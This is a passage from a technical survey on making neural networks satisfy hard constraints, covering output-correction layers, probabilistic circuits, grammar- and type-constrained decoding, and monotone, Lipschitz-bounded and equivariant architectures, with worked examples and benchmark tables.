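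y = u₀ + r·(q − u₀),

where r lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the distance from the anchor to the raw output.

For the vehicle at a distance of 0.52, suppose the allowed speeds run from 0 to 0.52 and the anchor is 0.26. The layer outputs a speed that lies a fraction r of the way from the anchor to the upper limit. If d is the distance from the anchor to the raw speed, one possible choice is r = 0.1 + 0.9·d²/(d² + 0.1). A raw speed of 0.616 then becomes 0.417, and a raw speed of 0.70 becomes 0.440. Because the two results differ, the gradient is no longer zero.

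The layer also changes outputs that were already allowed, for example from 0.40 to 0.295, so developers can't simply add it to a finished network. The output approaches the limit but never reaches it, which is a problem if the best speed is exactly 0.52. The gradient still shrinks as the raw output moves far outside the set. The constraints must be convex, and if they depend on the input, the layer may need a new anchor for each prediction.

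### What each layer accepts and costs

| Method | Constraints | Are they met exactly? | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintNet | Sets with known corners | Yes | One weighted average, over possibly many corners |
| HardNet | Independent linear constraints, no more than one row per output | Yes | One matrix formula |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear constraints | Yes | Up to 2^m − 1 candidates |
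| Soft-radial projection | Convex | Yes, but the output never reaches the limit | One formula for linear constraints and balls, a search along a line for other sets |
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities yes, inequalities to a tolerance | Repeated pairs of projections |
| DC3 | Nonlinear | Equalities if the solver succeeds, inequalities to a tolerance | Solving the equations, then 5 or 10 gradient steps in the experiments |
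| FSNet | Nonlinear | To a tolerance | Repeated steps to reduce the violation |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | To a tolerance | 500 correction steps in the experiment |

"Exactly" here ignores the rounding of computer arithmetic. All of the guarantees also assume that at least one allowed output exists for every input.

### What the approximation theorem promises

Min and Azizan prove that networks remain capable of universal approximation when the HardNet layer restricts their output. If a family of networks can come as close as desired to any function in some class, then the same networks with the HardNet layer can come as close as desired to any function in that class that meets the constraints. The proof assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded set, that A changes continuously with the input, and that the full-rank condition holds.

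The proof compares the error before and after correction. If f is a target function that meets the constraints, then for every input

‖f − y‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖·‖A‖) · ‖f − y_raw‖,

where ‖A‖ measures how much A can stretch a vector. The correction can therefore multiply the error only by a limited factor, and a sufficiently accurate raw network gives an accurate corrected one. For orthogonal projection onto a convex set, the correction never increases the error at all. If the correct speed at 0.52 is 0.50, moving the raw speed from 0.616 to 0.52 cuts the error from 0.116 to 0.02.

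Zhao and colleagues, and Schneider and Kuhn, prove similar theorems for their own layers. All of these theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and they don't specify how large the network must be or how many examples it needs. The vanishing gradient at 0.52 is compatible with the theorem, because better weights exist even though that example doesn't lead training towards them. The factor in the inequality can also be very large when two constraints are nearly parallel, so the raw network must be far more accurate to compensate.

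### Comparison with penalty training

Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, minimising an objective subject to 50 equality and 50 inequality constraints. They compared HardNet with a conventional solver, an unconstrained network, a network trained with a penalty, and DC3.

| Method | Objective | Largest equality violation | Time on the test set | Training time |
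|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| Unconstrained network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.32 ms | 78 s |
| Penalty training | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 9.6 ms | 3,607 s |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0 | 6.7 ms | 1,344 s |

The unconstrained network got a lower objective than the solver only by breaking the constraints. The network trained with a penalty satisfied all the inequalities but slightly violated all 50 equalities. HardNet came within about 1% of the solver's objective and ran over 170 times faster than the solver, but took 17 times as long to train as the penalty network.

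In another test, the networks were trained on 50 points from the middle of an input range and tested over the whole range. HardNet's mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the unconstrained network and 2.36 for the network trained with a penalty. The constraints were known over the whole range, so they gave HardNet correct information where it had no examples. The penalty applied only at the training points and did not help elsewhere.

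Zhao and colleagues chose problems with more constraints than outputs, which HardNet is not guaranteed to solve. On 1,000 optimisation problems with 5 outputs, HardNet broke nearly all the equalities by small amounts, while CAffNet broke none and came close to the conventional solver's objective value. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for the whole set, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for HardNet and 25.7 seconds for the solver. A transformer version of CAffNet also met every constraint, but its objective value was slightly worse than the penalty network's.

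HardNet++ was tested on planning a robot's path around an obstacle. The quantity to be minimized was on average 1.4% higher for its plans than for the conventional solver's, compared with 14% higher for DC3 and 25% for penalty training. Its worst violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006, about an eighth of the penalty network's, but still not zero after 500 steps. It also violated the equations of motion by up to 0.058, whereas DC3 satisfied them exactly.

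The evidence that vanishing gradients worsen results is mixed. In a test by Schneider and Kuhn, networks divided money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each. Soft-radial projection reached a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) of 0.70, compared with 0.46 for an adapted version of HardNet and 0.44 for orthogonal projection. However, RAYEN, an older method that moves disallowed outputs straight to the boundary, reached 0.60. In a second test, which assigned vehicles to 150 city zones, RAYEN, HardNet and DC3 served 84% of demand, the same as soft-radial projection, even though all three can lose gradients at the boundary. Only orthogonal projection did worse, at 72%.

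### Correcting only after training

Developers could also train an ordinary network and add the correction afterwards. This takes less computation, but training then optimises the uncorrected output, which the system may never use. Donti and colleagues tested this on quadratic problems whose best possible objective was −15.05. DC3 reached −13.46 when they used the inequality correction during training and only −1.39 when they added it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect with a robot that had to drive around obstacles to a goal. When they added their projection only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle before reaching the goal.

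The difference disappeared when Donti and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model of a 57-node electrical grid. Both versions reached an objective value of 3.82, compared with 3.81 for the conventional solver. They suggest that the inequalities may have been easier to satisfy in that problem.

Correcting outputs during training doesn't always remove the need for a penalty either. DC3 needs one to bring the raw output close to the allowed set, because a few gradient steps can't repair a large violation. Without the penalty, DC3's largest violation in the quadratic problems was 23.8. Developers therefore still have to choose the penalty weight λ.

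### Only the written requirement holds

The min layer keeps the small vehicle network from ever exceeding its speed limit, but the vehicle can still slow down as the obstacle gets farther away. Between distances of about 0.510 and 0.529, the layer holds the speed at the limit. Beyond 0.529, the raw speed is below the limit, so the layer has no effect. The raw speed is still falling from its spike, so the vehicle slows from about 0.53 to 0.43 as the distance grows from 0.529 to 0.54.

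| Distance | Raw speed | Speed after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.520 | 0.616 | 0.520 |
| 0.529 | 0.533 | 0.529 |
| 0.540 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

The requirement did not include monotonicity, and the min layer could not enforce it because the layer processes only one distance at a time. Designers can guarantee monotonicity by restricting the network's weights and how its units are connected.

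The layer also gives no warning when rules contradict each other, unless developers add a check. At a distance of 0.04, where the speed limit conflicts with the earlier minimum speed of 0.1, HardNet's formula changes a raw speed of 0.05 to 0.09, which is below the minimum and above the limit.

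## Excluding forbidden labels and token sequences

A label such as "pedestrian" is either present or absent, so a layer can't adjust it by just enough to satisfy a rule, as it can when lowering a speed. But networks that choose labels or words usually give each possible answer a probability. A layer can enforce a rule by setting the probability of every answer that breaks it to zero, then rescaling the rest to add up to 1.

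### Three labels and one forbidden combination

Suppose a network uses a vehicle's sensor data to assign three yes-or-no labels: "pedestrian in the path", "vehicle moving" and "brake". The vehicle must brake if it is moving and a pedestrian is in its path, which rules out only one of the eight combinations of labels. The network treats the labels as independent and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4.

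| Pedestrian | Moving | Brake | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.288 | 0.507 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.432 | 0 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| yes | no | no | 0.048 | 0.085 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.072 | 0.127 |
| no | yes | no | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| no | no | yes | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| no | no | no | 0.012 | 0.021 |

The allowed combinations have a total probability of 0.568, so the layer divides each of their probabilities by 0.568. The layer changes the most probable combination from the forbidden one to the one in the first row, in which the vehicle brakes.

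Rescaling also changes the probabilities of the other labels. "Brake" rises from 40% to 70%, but "pedestrian" falls from 80% to 65%, because the rule also holds when nobody is in the path. The layer guarantees only that the three labels are consistent, so any of them can still be wrong.

### Compiling a rule into a circuit

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, turn this calculation into a layer that can replace the last layer of a classifier. For an input x and a combination of labels y, the layer computes

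p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the probability before the rule applies, c is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if not, and Z is the sum of q·c over all combinations. In the example, Z is 0.568. Semantic loss, one of the training penalties described earlier, also uses Z when the labels are independent, but training with it only tends to raise Z. The layer multiplies q by c and divides by Z, so forbidden combinations have probability zero whatever the weights.

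Adding up Z one combination at a time soon becomes impossible, since 144 labels have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. Ahmed and colleagues therefore compile the rule into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. The circuit for the example first considers whether there is a pedestrian, and then whether the vehicle is moving:

Z = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.568.

If there is no pedestrian (0.2), every combination of the other labels is allowed, so the circuit doesn't need to list them. The same applies if there is a pedestrian but the vehicle is stationary (0.1). A rule with 20 conditions instead of two would have over 2 million combinations, but its circuit would need only 20 such steps.

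This works because the branches of each addition exclude one another and the factors of each multiplication involve different labels. The distribution q can also be a circuit, so it can represent correlations between labels. If the two circuits divide the labels in compatible ways, the time to compute Z grows at most with the product of their sizes.

No known method produces a small circuit for every rule. If every label has a probability of one half, Z is the fraction of label combinations that the rule allows, so computing Z amounts to counting the solutions of a logical formula. Even finding out whether a formula has any solution is as hard as the 3-SAT puzzle from the discussion of verifiers. Developers compile the rule only once, but if the circuit is huge, every prediction takes a lot of computation.

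### Valid paths on a map

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the video game Warcraft II. The network had to mark the path with the lowest total weight between opposite corners of a 12 × 12 grid, where crossing some terrain adds more weight.

| Network | Exactly the right path | Valid path | Individual labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 55.0% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
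| Trained with semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% | 97.7% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 78.2% | 100% | 96.3% |

The layer got slightly fewer individual labels right but produced far more correct paths. An ordinary network can miss a single square and leave a gap, which barely affects the last column but makes the path unusable. When the layer makes a mistake, it still returns a complete path, usually one only slightly worse than the best.

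The drawback was the circuit's size, which Ahmed and colleagues give as 10¹⁰. Finding the most probable combination can also be harder than computing Z, so they used a faster approximation for circuits that don't allow an exact search.

### Applying rules in a fixed order

Some layers avoid computing Z by restricting the form of the rules. The simplest case is a hierarchy of labels, such as "every cat is an animal". The layer raises the score of "animal" to at least the score of "cat", which takes one comparison. Ahmed and colleagues tested their own layer against HMCNN, a network designed for such hierarchies. Both always produced consistent labels, but their layer got the complete set of labels right more often than HMCNN on 11 of 12 datasets.

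CCN+, developed by Giunchiglia and colleagues, handles a wider range of rules. Layers of this kind put the labels in order and write each rule so that earlier labels determine a later one. In the braking example, the layer can leave the first two scores unchanged and set the third to

max(0.4, min(0.8, 0.9)) = 0.8.

If a score above 0.5 means "yes", the rule always holds, because the "brake" score is at least as high as the lower of the other two. However, the order of the labels determines which one changes. If "pedestrian" comes last, the equivalent rule is "if the vehicle is moving and not braking, there is no pedestrian". The layer then satisfies the rule by lowering the pedestrian score from 0.8 to 0.4, which changes the output to "no pedestrian".

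The preparation can still be difficult. If the rules are that A requires C and B excludes C, no value of C is possible when A and B are both true. Developers therefore have to add the implied rule "not both A and B", and in the worst case the number of added rules grows rapidly.

*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compares CCN+ with two alternatives on artificial tasks with yes-or-no labels. One uses a logic solver to find the allowed combination that changes the fewest labels. The other, a sequential model, predicts each label from the input and the labels before it, without being given the rules.

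| Rules per label | Violations, plain network | Accuracy change, CCN+ | Accuracy change, solver | Accuracy change, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

CCN+ removed all violations but made no clear difference to accuracy, because the changes in accuracy were about as large as their margins of error. The sequential model was the most accurate but still broke the rules in up to 1.1% of cases at these settings. With 16,000 training examples instead of 400, the solver's advantage over the plain network fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, presumably because the network had learned more of the rules from the data. The preparation step for a related layer for numerical outputs timed out with more than two rules per output.

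### Masking tokens in a language model

Language models also predict one item at a time, in their case tokens, and developers can restrict each choice. Chiatti and colleagues class this technique with shield layers. The rules usually take the form of a grammar, a formal description of every valid string in a language such as JSON, a common data format. *Grammar-constrained decoding* then works as follows:

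```
text = ""
repeat:
    compute the model's probability for every possible next token
    set it to zero for each token that cannot lead to a valid string
    rescale the other probabilities and sample a token
    if the token marks the end of the text: stop
    add the token to text and update the parser
```

The parser is a program that tracks the text's current position in the grammar. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), it takes the unfinished text and returns the set of allowed next tokens. If a model has written `{"speed":`, the grammar requires a value next, so a closing bracket gets probability zero.

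Tokens often don't match the grammar's units. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a language with the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the letters "bv", the parser has not yet received a complete operator, so a second component, the lexer, has to track which operators remain possible. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) speeds up the masking by computing in advance how the model's tokens can combine into the grammar's units.

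If the model finishes and the parser is correct, the text is guaranteed to match the grammar. The content may still be wrong. For example, {"speed": 0.6} is valid JSON but breaks the vehicle's speed limit at a distance of 0.52. The model may also never finish. It could keep adding permitted digits to the number until it reaches the length limit and leaves an invalid fragment.

A grammar may also miss some of the format's own rules. TOML, a format for configuration files, doesn't allow the same key to appear twice, but its grammar can't express this rule. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without constraints, the model Qwen-2.5-32B made 102 errors in 1,000 documents, 66 of them conflicting keys.

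### How masking distorts the probabilities

Masking checks whether a token can lead to a valid string, but not how likely the model is to produce a valid string after choosing that token. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Without constraints on the rest, its output is valid in 1% of cases after A and 90% after B.

| First token | Probability | Valid completions | Valid strings | Share of valid strings | Share with masking |
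|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% | 10% |

Of the valid strings that the model generates without masking, 91% begin with B. Masking allows both A and B as first tokens because each can begin a valid string, so 90% of the outputs still begin with A. The mask then forces the model into continuations to which it assigns very low probability.

The correct method would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model completes the string validly after it, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B before rescaling, so B should be ten times as likely as A. As with Z, computing the chance of a valid completion exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of a vast number of possible outputs.

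### Corrections and their cost

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, in which the model generates complete strings without constraints and developers keep only the valid ones. Here 9.9% of strings are valid, so getting one valid string takes about ten attempts on average. If only one in a million were valid, it would take about a million attempts, which would make the method impractical.

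Grammar-aligned decoding aims for the same distribution with fewer wasted attempts. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each path. Suppose all the invalid continuations of A fail at the very next token. After generating one string that begins with A, ASAp lowers A's weight from 0.9 to 0.009. B keeps its weight of 0.1, so the next string begins with B 92% of the time. Real grammars have far more branches, so ASAp must generate more strings to explore them.

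Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long as plain masking. They also timed two other methods against their own, SHIM. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which repeatedly revises a valid string, was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM for each valid output. CARS, an adaptive form of rejection sampling, took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return its first valid output and rejected 44–62% of its attempts.

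SHIM does most of its work before use. For each grammar, developers generate 1,000 unconstrained texts and train a small model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by this estimate, which takes at most 1.25 times as long as masking alone. On average, its KL divergence from the correct distribution was 4 to 5 times smaller than that of masking and about 10 times smaller than that of ASAp, so ASAp was less accurate than masking with the number of samples used. SHIM is approximate because two texts that leave the parser and lexer in the same state get the same estimate, even if the model would continue them differently.

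Developers can also change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. The reward is high when the output is likely given the input and the input is easy to reconstruct from the output. Across three tasks, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over constrained decoding that always takes the most probable allowed token. The method requires retraining the model but adds no computation during use.

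### Adding type rules to generated code

Grammar rules prevent only a small share of the errors in generated programs. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript programs were syntax errors. The other 94% broke type rules, which determine, for example, whether a function accepts a number or text.

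Mündler and colleagues therefore extended the parser to track the type of every variable and expression. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. A grammar alone would allow a comma next, which leads to a type error. The extended parser searches for operations that turn a number into text, finds `.toString()`, and allows the model to continue with that.

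Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step exceeded the five-minute limit on every problem. Mündler and colleagues instead sampled a token from the model and checked only that one, sampling again if it failed. With the smallest model they tested, the first token sampled passed 99.4% of the time. The median time per program still rose by 39% on the HumanEval problems and by 52% on the MBPP problems.

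The constraints cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP when the models wrote new programs. The share of programs that passed all their tests rose, in relative terms, by 3.5% when the models wrote new programs and by 37% when they repaired programs that didn't compile.

### Why two tests of the same method disagree

Biagiola and colleagues tested the same type constraints on the same six models and found that the constraints usually lowered the share of correct programs. The table shows results for HumanEval.

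| Model | Mündler and colleagues: no constraint | With types | Biagiola and colleagues: no constraint | With types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

The main difference is which programs the constraints affected. Mündler and colleagues first let the model write without constraints, kept every program that compiled, and applied the constraints only when the model retried those that didn't. Since a program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, this procedure could raise the score but never lower it. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt itself. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including those the model would have written correctly without them.

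The type checker supports only part of TypeScript. Biagiola and colleagues ran it on 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written without constraints and that compiled, and it rejected 982 of them. One program called a function, isPalindrome, that it defined further down. TypeScript allows this but the checker doesn't, so under the constraints the model called the built-in function isNaN instead. The resulting program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

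Biagiola and colleagues used TOML to separate the effect of constraints from that of an incomplete checker, because TOML is simple enough for a grammar to accept every valid document. They then removed small features from the grammar. The table shows the share of documents that matched the reference answer exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
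| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, because about 41% of its unconstrained documents were invalid. The largest model made almost no syntax errors, so it had nothing to gain. Forbidding one optional space made nearly all of the largest model's attempts run out of time or tokens, although every document can be written without that space. Forbidding comments didn't harm any of the models.

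Biagiola and colleagues also trained two models to write programs that the TypeScript checker accepts. After training, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, but the retrained model scored 82.0% without constraints. When the checker is incomplete, developers can avoid this loss by letting the model write without constraints first and applying them only if the program fails, as Mündler and colleagues did, but each failure then requires a second generation.

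## Architectures that have the property whatever the weights

A correction layer or a token mask changes the answers of a network that could otherwise break the rule. Designers can instead restrict the network's internal structure, so that it cannot represent any function that breaks the rule. If θ stands for all the weights and f_θ for the network they define, the guarantee has the form

for every θ, f_θ has the property.

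Chiatti and colleagues use the term "verified by design" for networks that have a property whatever their weights. Designers prove the property on paper before training, and training cannot invalidate the proof.

The proof usually works one layer at a time. Designers look for a property that holds for a whole chain of layers whenever it holds for each one. The same argument works for any number of layers, so a few lines of algebra can cover a network far too large for a verifier to check.

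### Monotone networks

A composition of monotone functions is monotone. If f and g are both monotone and x ≤ x′, then g(x) ≤ g(x′), and therefore f(g(x)) ≤ f(g(x′)).

A layer Wx + b is monotone if W contains no negative weights, and ReLU is monotone too, so a network built from such layers is monotone whatever the sizes of its weights. The small vehicle network is not monotone because its weight of −20 turns the slope negative at a distance of 0.52. To keep weights from going negative, designers typically let training adjust a number w that can have either sign, and use |w| or w² as the weight.

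This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a monotone network can also have negative weights. With ReLU, the condition excludes far too many functions, because it forces the whole network to be convex. ReLU is itself convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the input grows. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to one.

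Suppose the vehicle should drive at the limit x up to a top speed of 0.5 and then hold that speed. The slope of this function falls from 1 to 0, so it is not convex. The value of a convex function at x = 0.5 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 1. If the network is within e of the desired speed everywhere, then

0.5 − e ≤ [(0 + e) + (0.5 + e)]/2,

which gives e ≥ 0.125. Neither more training nor more units can reduce the largest error below 0.125.

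The older remedy was to replace ReLU with an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) restates a theorem of Daniels and Velikova that a network with non-negative weights and a suitable non-decreasing activation can approximate any non-decreasing function, using as many hidden layers as there are inputs. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that four layers are enough when the activations are step functions, and that monotone networks can need many more units than ordinary ones. S-shaped functions are nearly flat at both ends, so gradients tend to vanish. They also limit the network's output to a fixed range, so the network cannot follow a trend beyond the training data.

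Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that ReLU is sufficient if layers alternate between it and its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which bends the other way. Four layers can then approximate any monotone function. Making every weight zero or negative has the same effect, because two decreasing steps in a row produce an increasing one. The desired speed above becomes

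0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) = min(x, 0.5),

where both weights are −1.

Networks of this kind can be hard to start training. If the biases are zero and the inputs positive, every ReLU in the first layer outputs zero and the gradient disappears. Sartor and colleagues therefore designed a layer whose weights can take either sign:

y = W⁺ReLU(x) + W⁻ReLU(−x) + b.

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. As x increases, ReLU(x) cannot fall and ReLU(−x) cannot rise. Multiplying ReLU(−x) by a negative weight reverses its direction, so neither term can fall. Training sets the sign of each weight, which determines which way the function bends.

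The table compares this layer with the older sigmoid design and with a method that trains using a penalty and then proves monotonicity.

| Dataset and measure | Penalty, then proof | Non-negative weights with sigmoid | New layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), accuracy | 68.8% | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan defaults, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.4% |
| Blog feedback, error | 0.159 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
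| Car fuel economy, error | not tested | 10.31 | 7.34 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | not tested | 89% | 94% |

Architectures with monotonicity built in did at least as well as training with a penalty and then proving monotonicity on all three datasets where Sartor and colleagues could compare them, though most of the differences were small. The built-in designs also need no proof after training. The comparison doesn't include an unrestricted neural network, so it doesn't show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. That reduction may depend on how many inputs the requirement covers, which was only 8 of 280 in the blog data.

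### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function has Lipschitz constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. If g has constant K and f has constant L, then a change in x changes g(x) by at most K times as much, and f(g(x)) by at most LK times as much. The constants of the layers therefore multiply.

For a layer Wx + b, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has constant 1. In the vehicle network, the two layers have norms of 2 and 24.5, so the product bound is 49, but the network's steepest slope is only 10.8. The bound is loose because it uses each layer's largest stretch factor, even if the previous layer never produces a change in the direction that is stretched most.

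To guarantee L ≤ 1, designers can divide W by its spectral norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. Murray explains that power iteration, a common way to calculate the norm, approaches it from below, so dividing by the result can leave a layer slightly above the limit. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above.

Designers can also use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. This helps in deep networks because a matrix with norm 1 may still shrink most directions, and if each of 20 layers halves the difference between two inputs, that difference ends up about a million times smaller. Orthogonal layers preserve the size of every difference, although the ReLUs between them can still remove some.

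When a network's Lipschitz constant is fixed in advance, a classifier's robust radius can be calculated from its scores. By the earlier test, the label cannot change within a distance ε if m > L·ε, where m is the margin between the two highest scores and L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. If the vector of scores has constant 1, L is at most √2, because the two scores can move in opposite directions. The label then cannot change within a distance of m/√2. For scores of 0.9 and 0.4, this radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

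The calculation takes one run of the network and a subtraction. According to Murray, researchers have recently applied such certification to models with billions of parameters, far more than any network in the 2026 verification competition. The rounding errors discussed earlier still need a separate allowance.

### Building in the speed limit

A Lipschitz constant of 1 also enforces the vehicle's speed limit if the speed at contact is zero. If f(0) = 0, then

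f(x) ≤ |f(x) − f(0)| ≤ x.

Designers can make f(0) = 0 by taking any network h with Lipschitz constant 1 and setting f(x) = h(x) − h(0). Removing all the biases would also work, but a ReLU network without biases can represent only straight lines through the origin when its input is a single non-negative number.

This design forbids many safe functions. Suppose the vehicle should travel at 0.1 when the obstacle is at a distance of 0.5, and at 0.4 when the distance is 0.6. Both speeds are below the limit, but the slope between them is 3. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can increase the speed by only 0.1 between those distances, so its error is at least 0.1 at one of them. Raising the constant to 3 would allow the full increase but would guarantee only f(x) ≤ 3x. The slope limit makes sense only if it is a requirement in its own right, for example to stop small sensor errors from causing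 large changes in speed.

A better design for the speed limit alone is

f(x) = x·sigmoid(g(x)),

where g is any ordinary network. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between 0 and x. To produce the climb, g must rise from −1.39 at x = 0.5 to 0.69 at x = 0.6, which an ordinary network can easily represent.

This is close to ConstraintNet, the output layer in which the network sets only a fraction of x. The speed can approach the limit but never reach it. Unlike with the min layer, the gradient is never exactly zero when x is positive, but it becomes small near the limit. At a distance of 0.52 and 99% of the permitted speed, the speed changes at a rate of only about 0.005 per unit of g.

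Neither design guarantees that the vehicle goes faster when the obstacle is farther away. If g is monotone, then x·sigmoid(g(x)) is monotone too, because it is the product of two non-negative factors that never decrease as x grows. But sigmoid(g(x)) is the speed as a fraction of x, and if it never decreases, the vehicle cannot level off at a top speed of 0.4. A monotone network h followed by the min layer can level off, and it is still monotone because the smaller of two increasing functions is also increasing.

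| Design | Speed limit guaranteed | Monotonicity guaranteed | Can climb from 0.1 to 0.4 | Can level off at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x) − h(0), Lipschitz constant 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| x·sigmoid(g(x)) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| x·sigmoid(g(x)), g monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| min(h(x), x), h monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Equivariant networks

In some tasks, rotating the input should rotate the correct output in the same way. When a molecule turns by 90 degrees, for instance, the forces on its atoms turn with it, while its energy stays the same. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define a network f as equivariant to a group of transformations if

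f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in the group and every input x. If f(g·x) = f(x), as for the energy, the network is invariant. Equivariance also passes along a chain. If f₁ and f₂ are equivariant, then

f₂(f₁(g·x)) = f₂(g·f₁(x)) = g·f₂(f₁(x)).

A simple equivariant layer takes the positions r₁, r₂, … of neighbouring atoms, measured from a central atom, and returns φ(‖r₁‖)r₁ + φ(‖r₂‖)r₂ + …, where φ is a small network whose only input is a distance. If the only neighbour is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 away, and φ(5) = 0.2, the output is (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the neighbour to (−4, 3). The distance is still 5, so the output is (−0.8, 0.6), which is the old output after the same quarter turn. Other weights would change the factor 0.2, but the output would still turn with the input.

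Ordinary layers aren't generally equivariant to rotation. For example, rotating (3, 4) by 90° gives (−4, 3), but applying ReLU to each coordinate leaves the first vector unchanged and turns the second into (0, 3). Rotation-equivariant networks therefore need special operations, which take more computation as the directional information they process becomes more detailed.

### Built-in symmetry and scale

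An ordinary network can learn a symmetry from examples, especially with data augmentation, in which developers train it on randomly rotated copies of the data. *The Importance of Being Scalable* (2024) argues that increasingly complex built-in constraints hinder scaling and that their benefits will probably level off. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses a non-equivariant design with data augmentation. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant one.

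Brehmer and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on a different task, predicting how solid objects move and collide. They trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one of similar structure, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per model. At every budget in this range, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary transformer's. When data were scarce, augmentation closed the gap if training passed over the data thousands of times.

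As computing power increased, the errors of both networks fell at about the same rate. At that rate, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its error and match the equivariant one. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of 10 in training time. The equivariant network's code used the GPUs less efficiently, so much of the network's advantage could disappear in practice.

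In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the gap widens with scale. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The paper fits the error to F·C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation, so a larger γ means the error falls faster as computation increases.

| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | γ | Fall in error with 10 times the computation |
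|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message-passing network | None | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed equivariant features | 0.40 | 60% |

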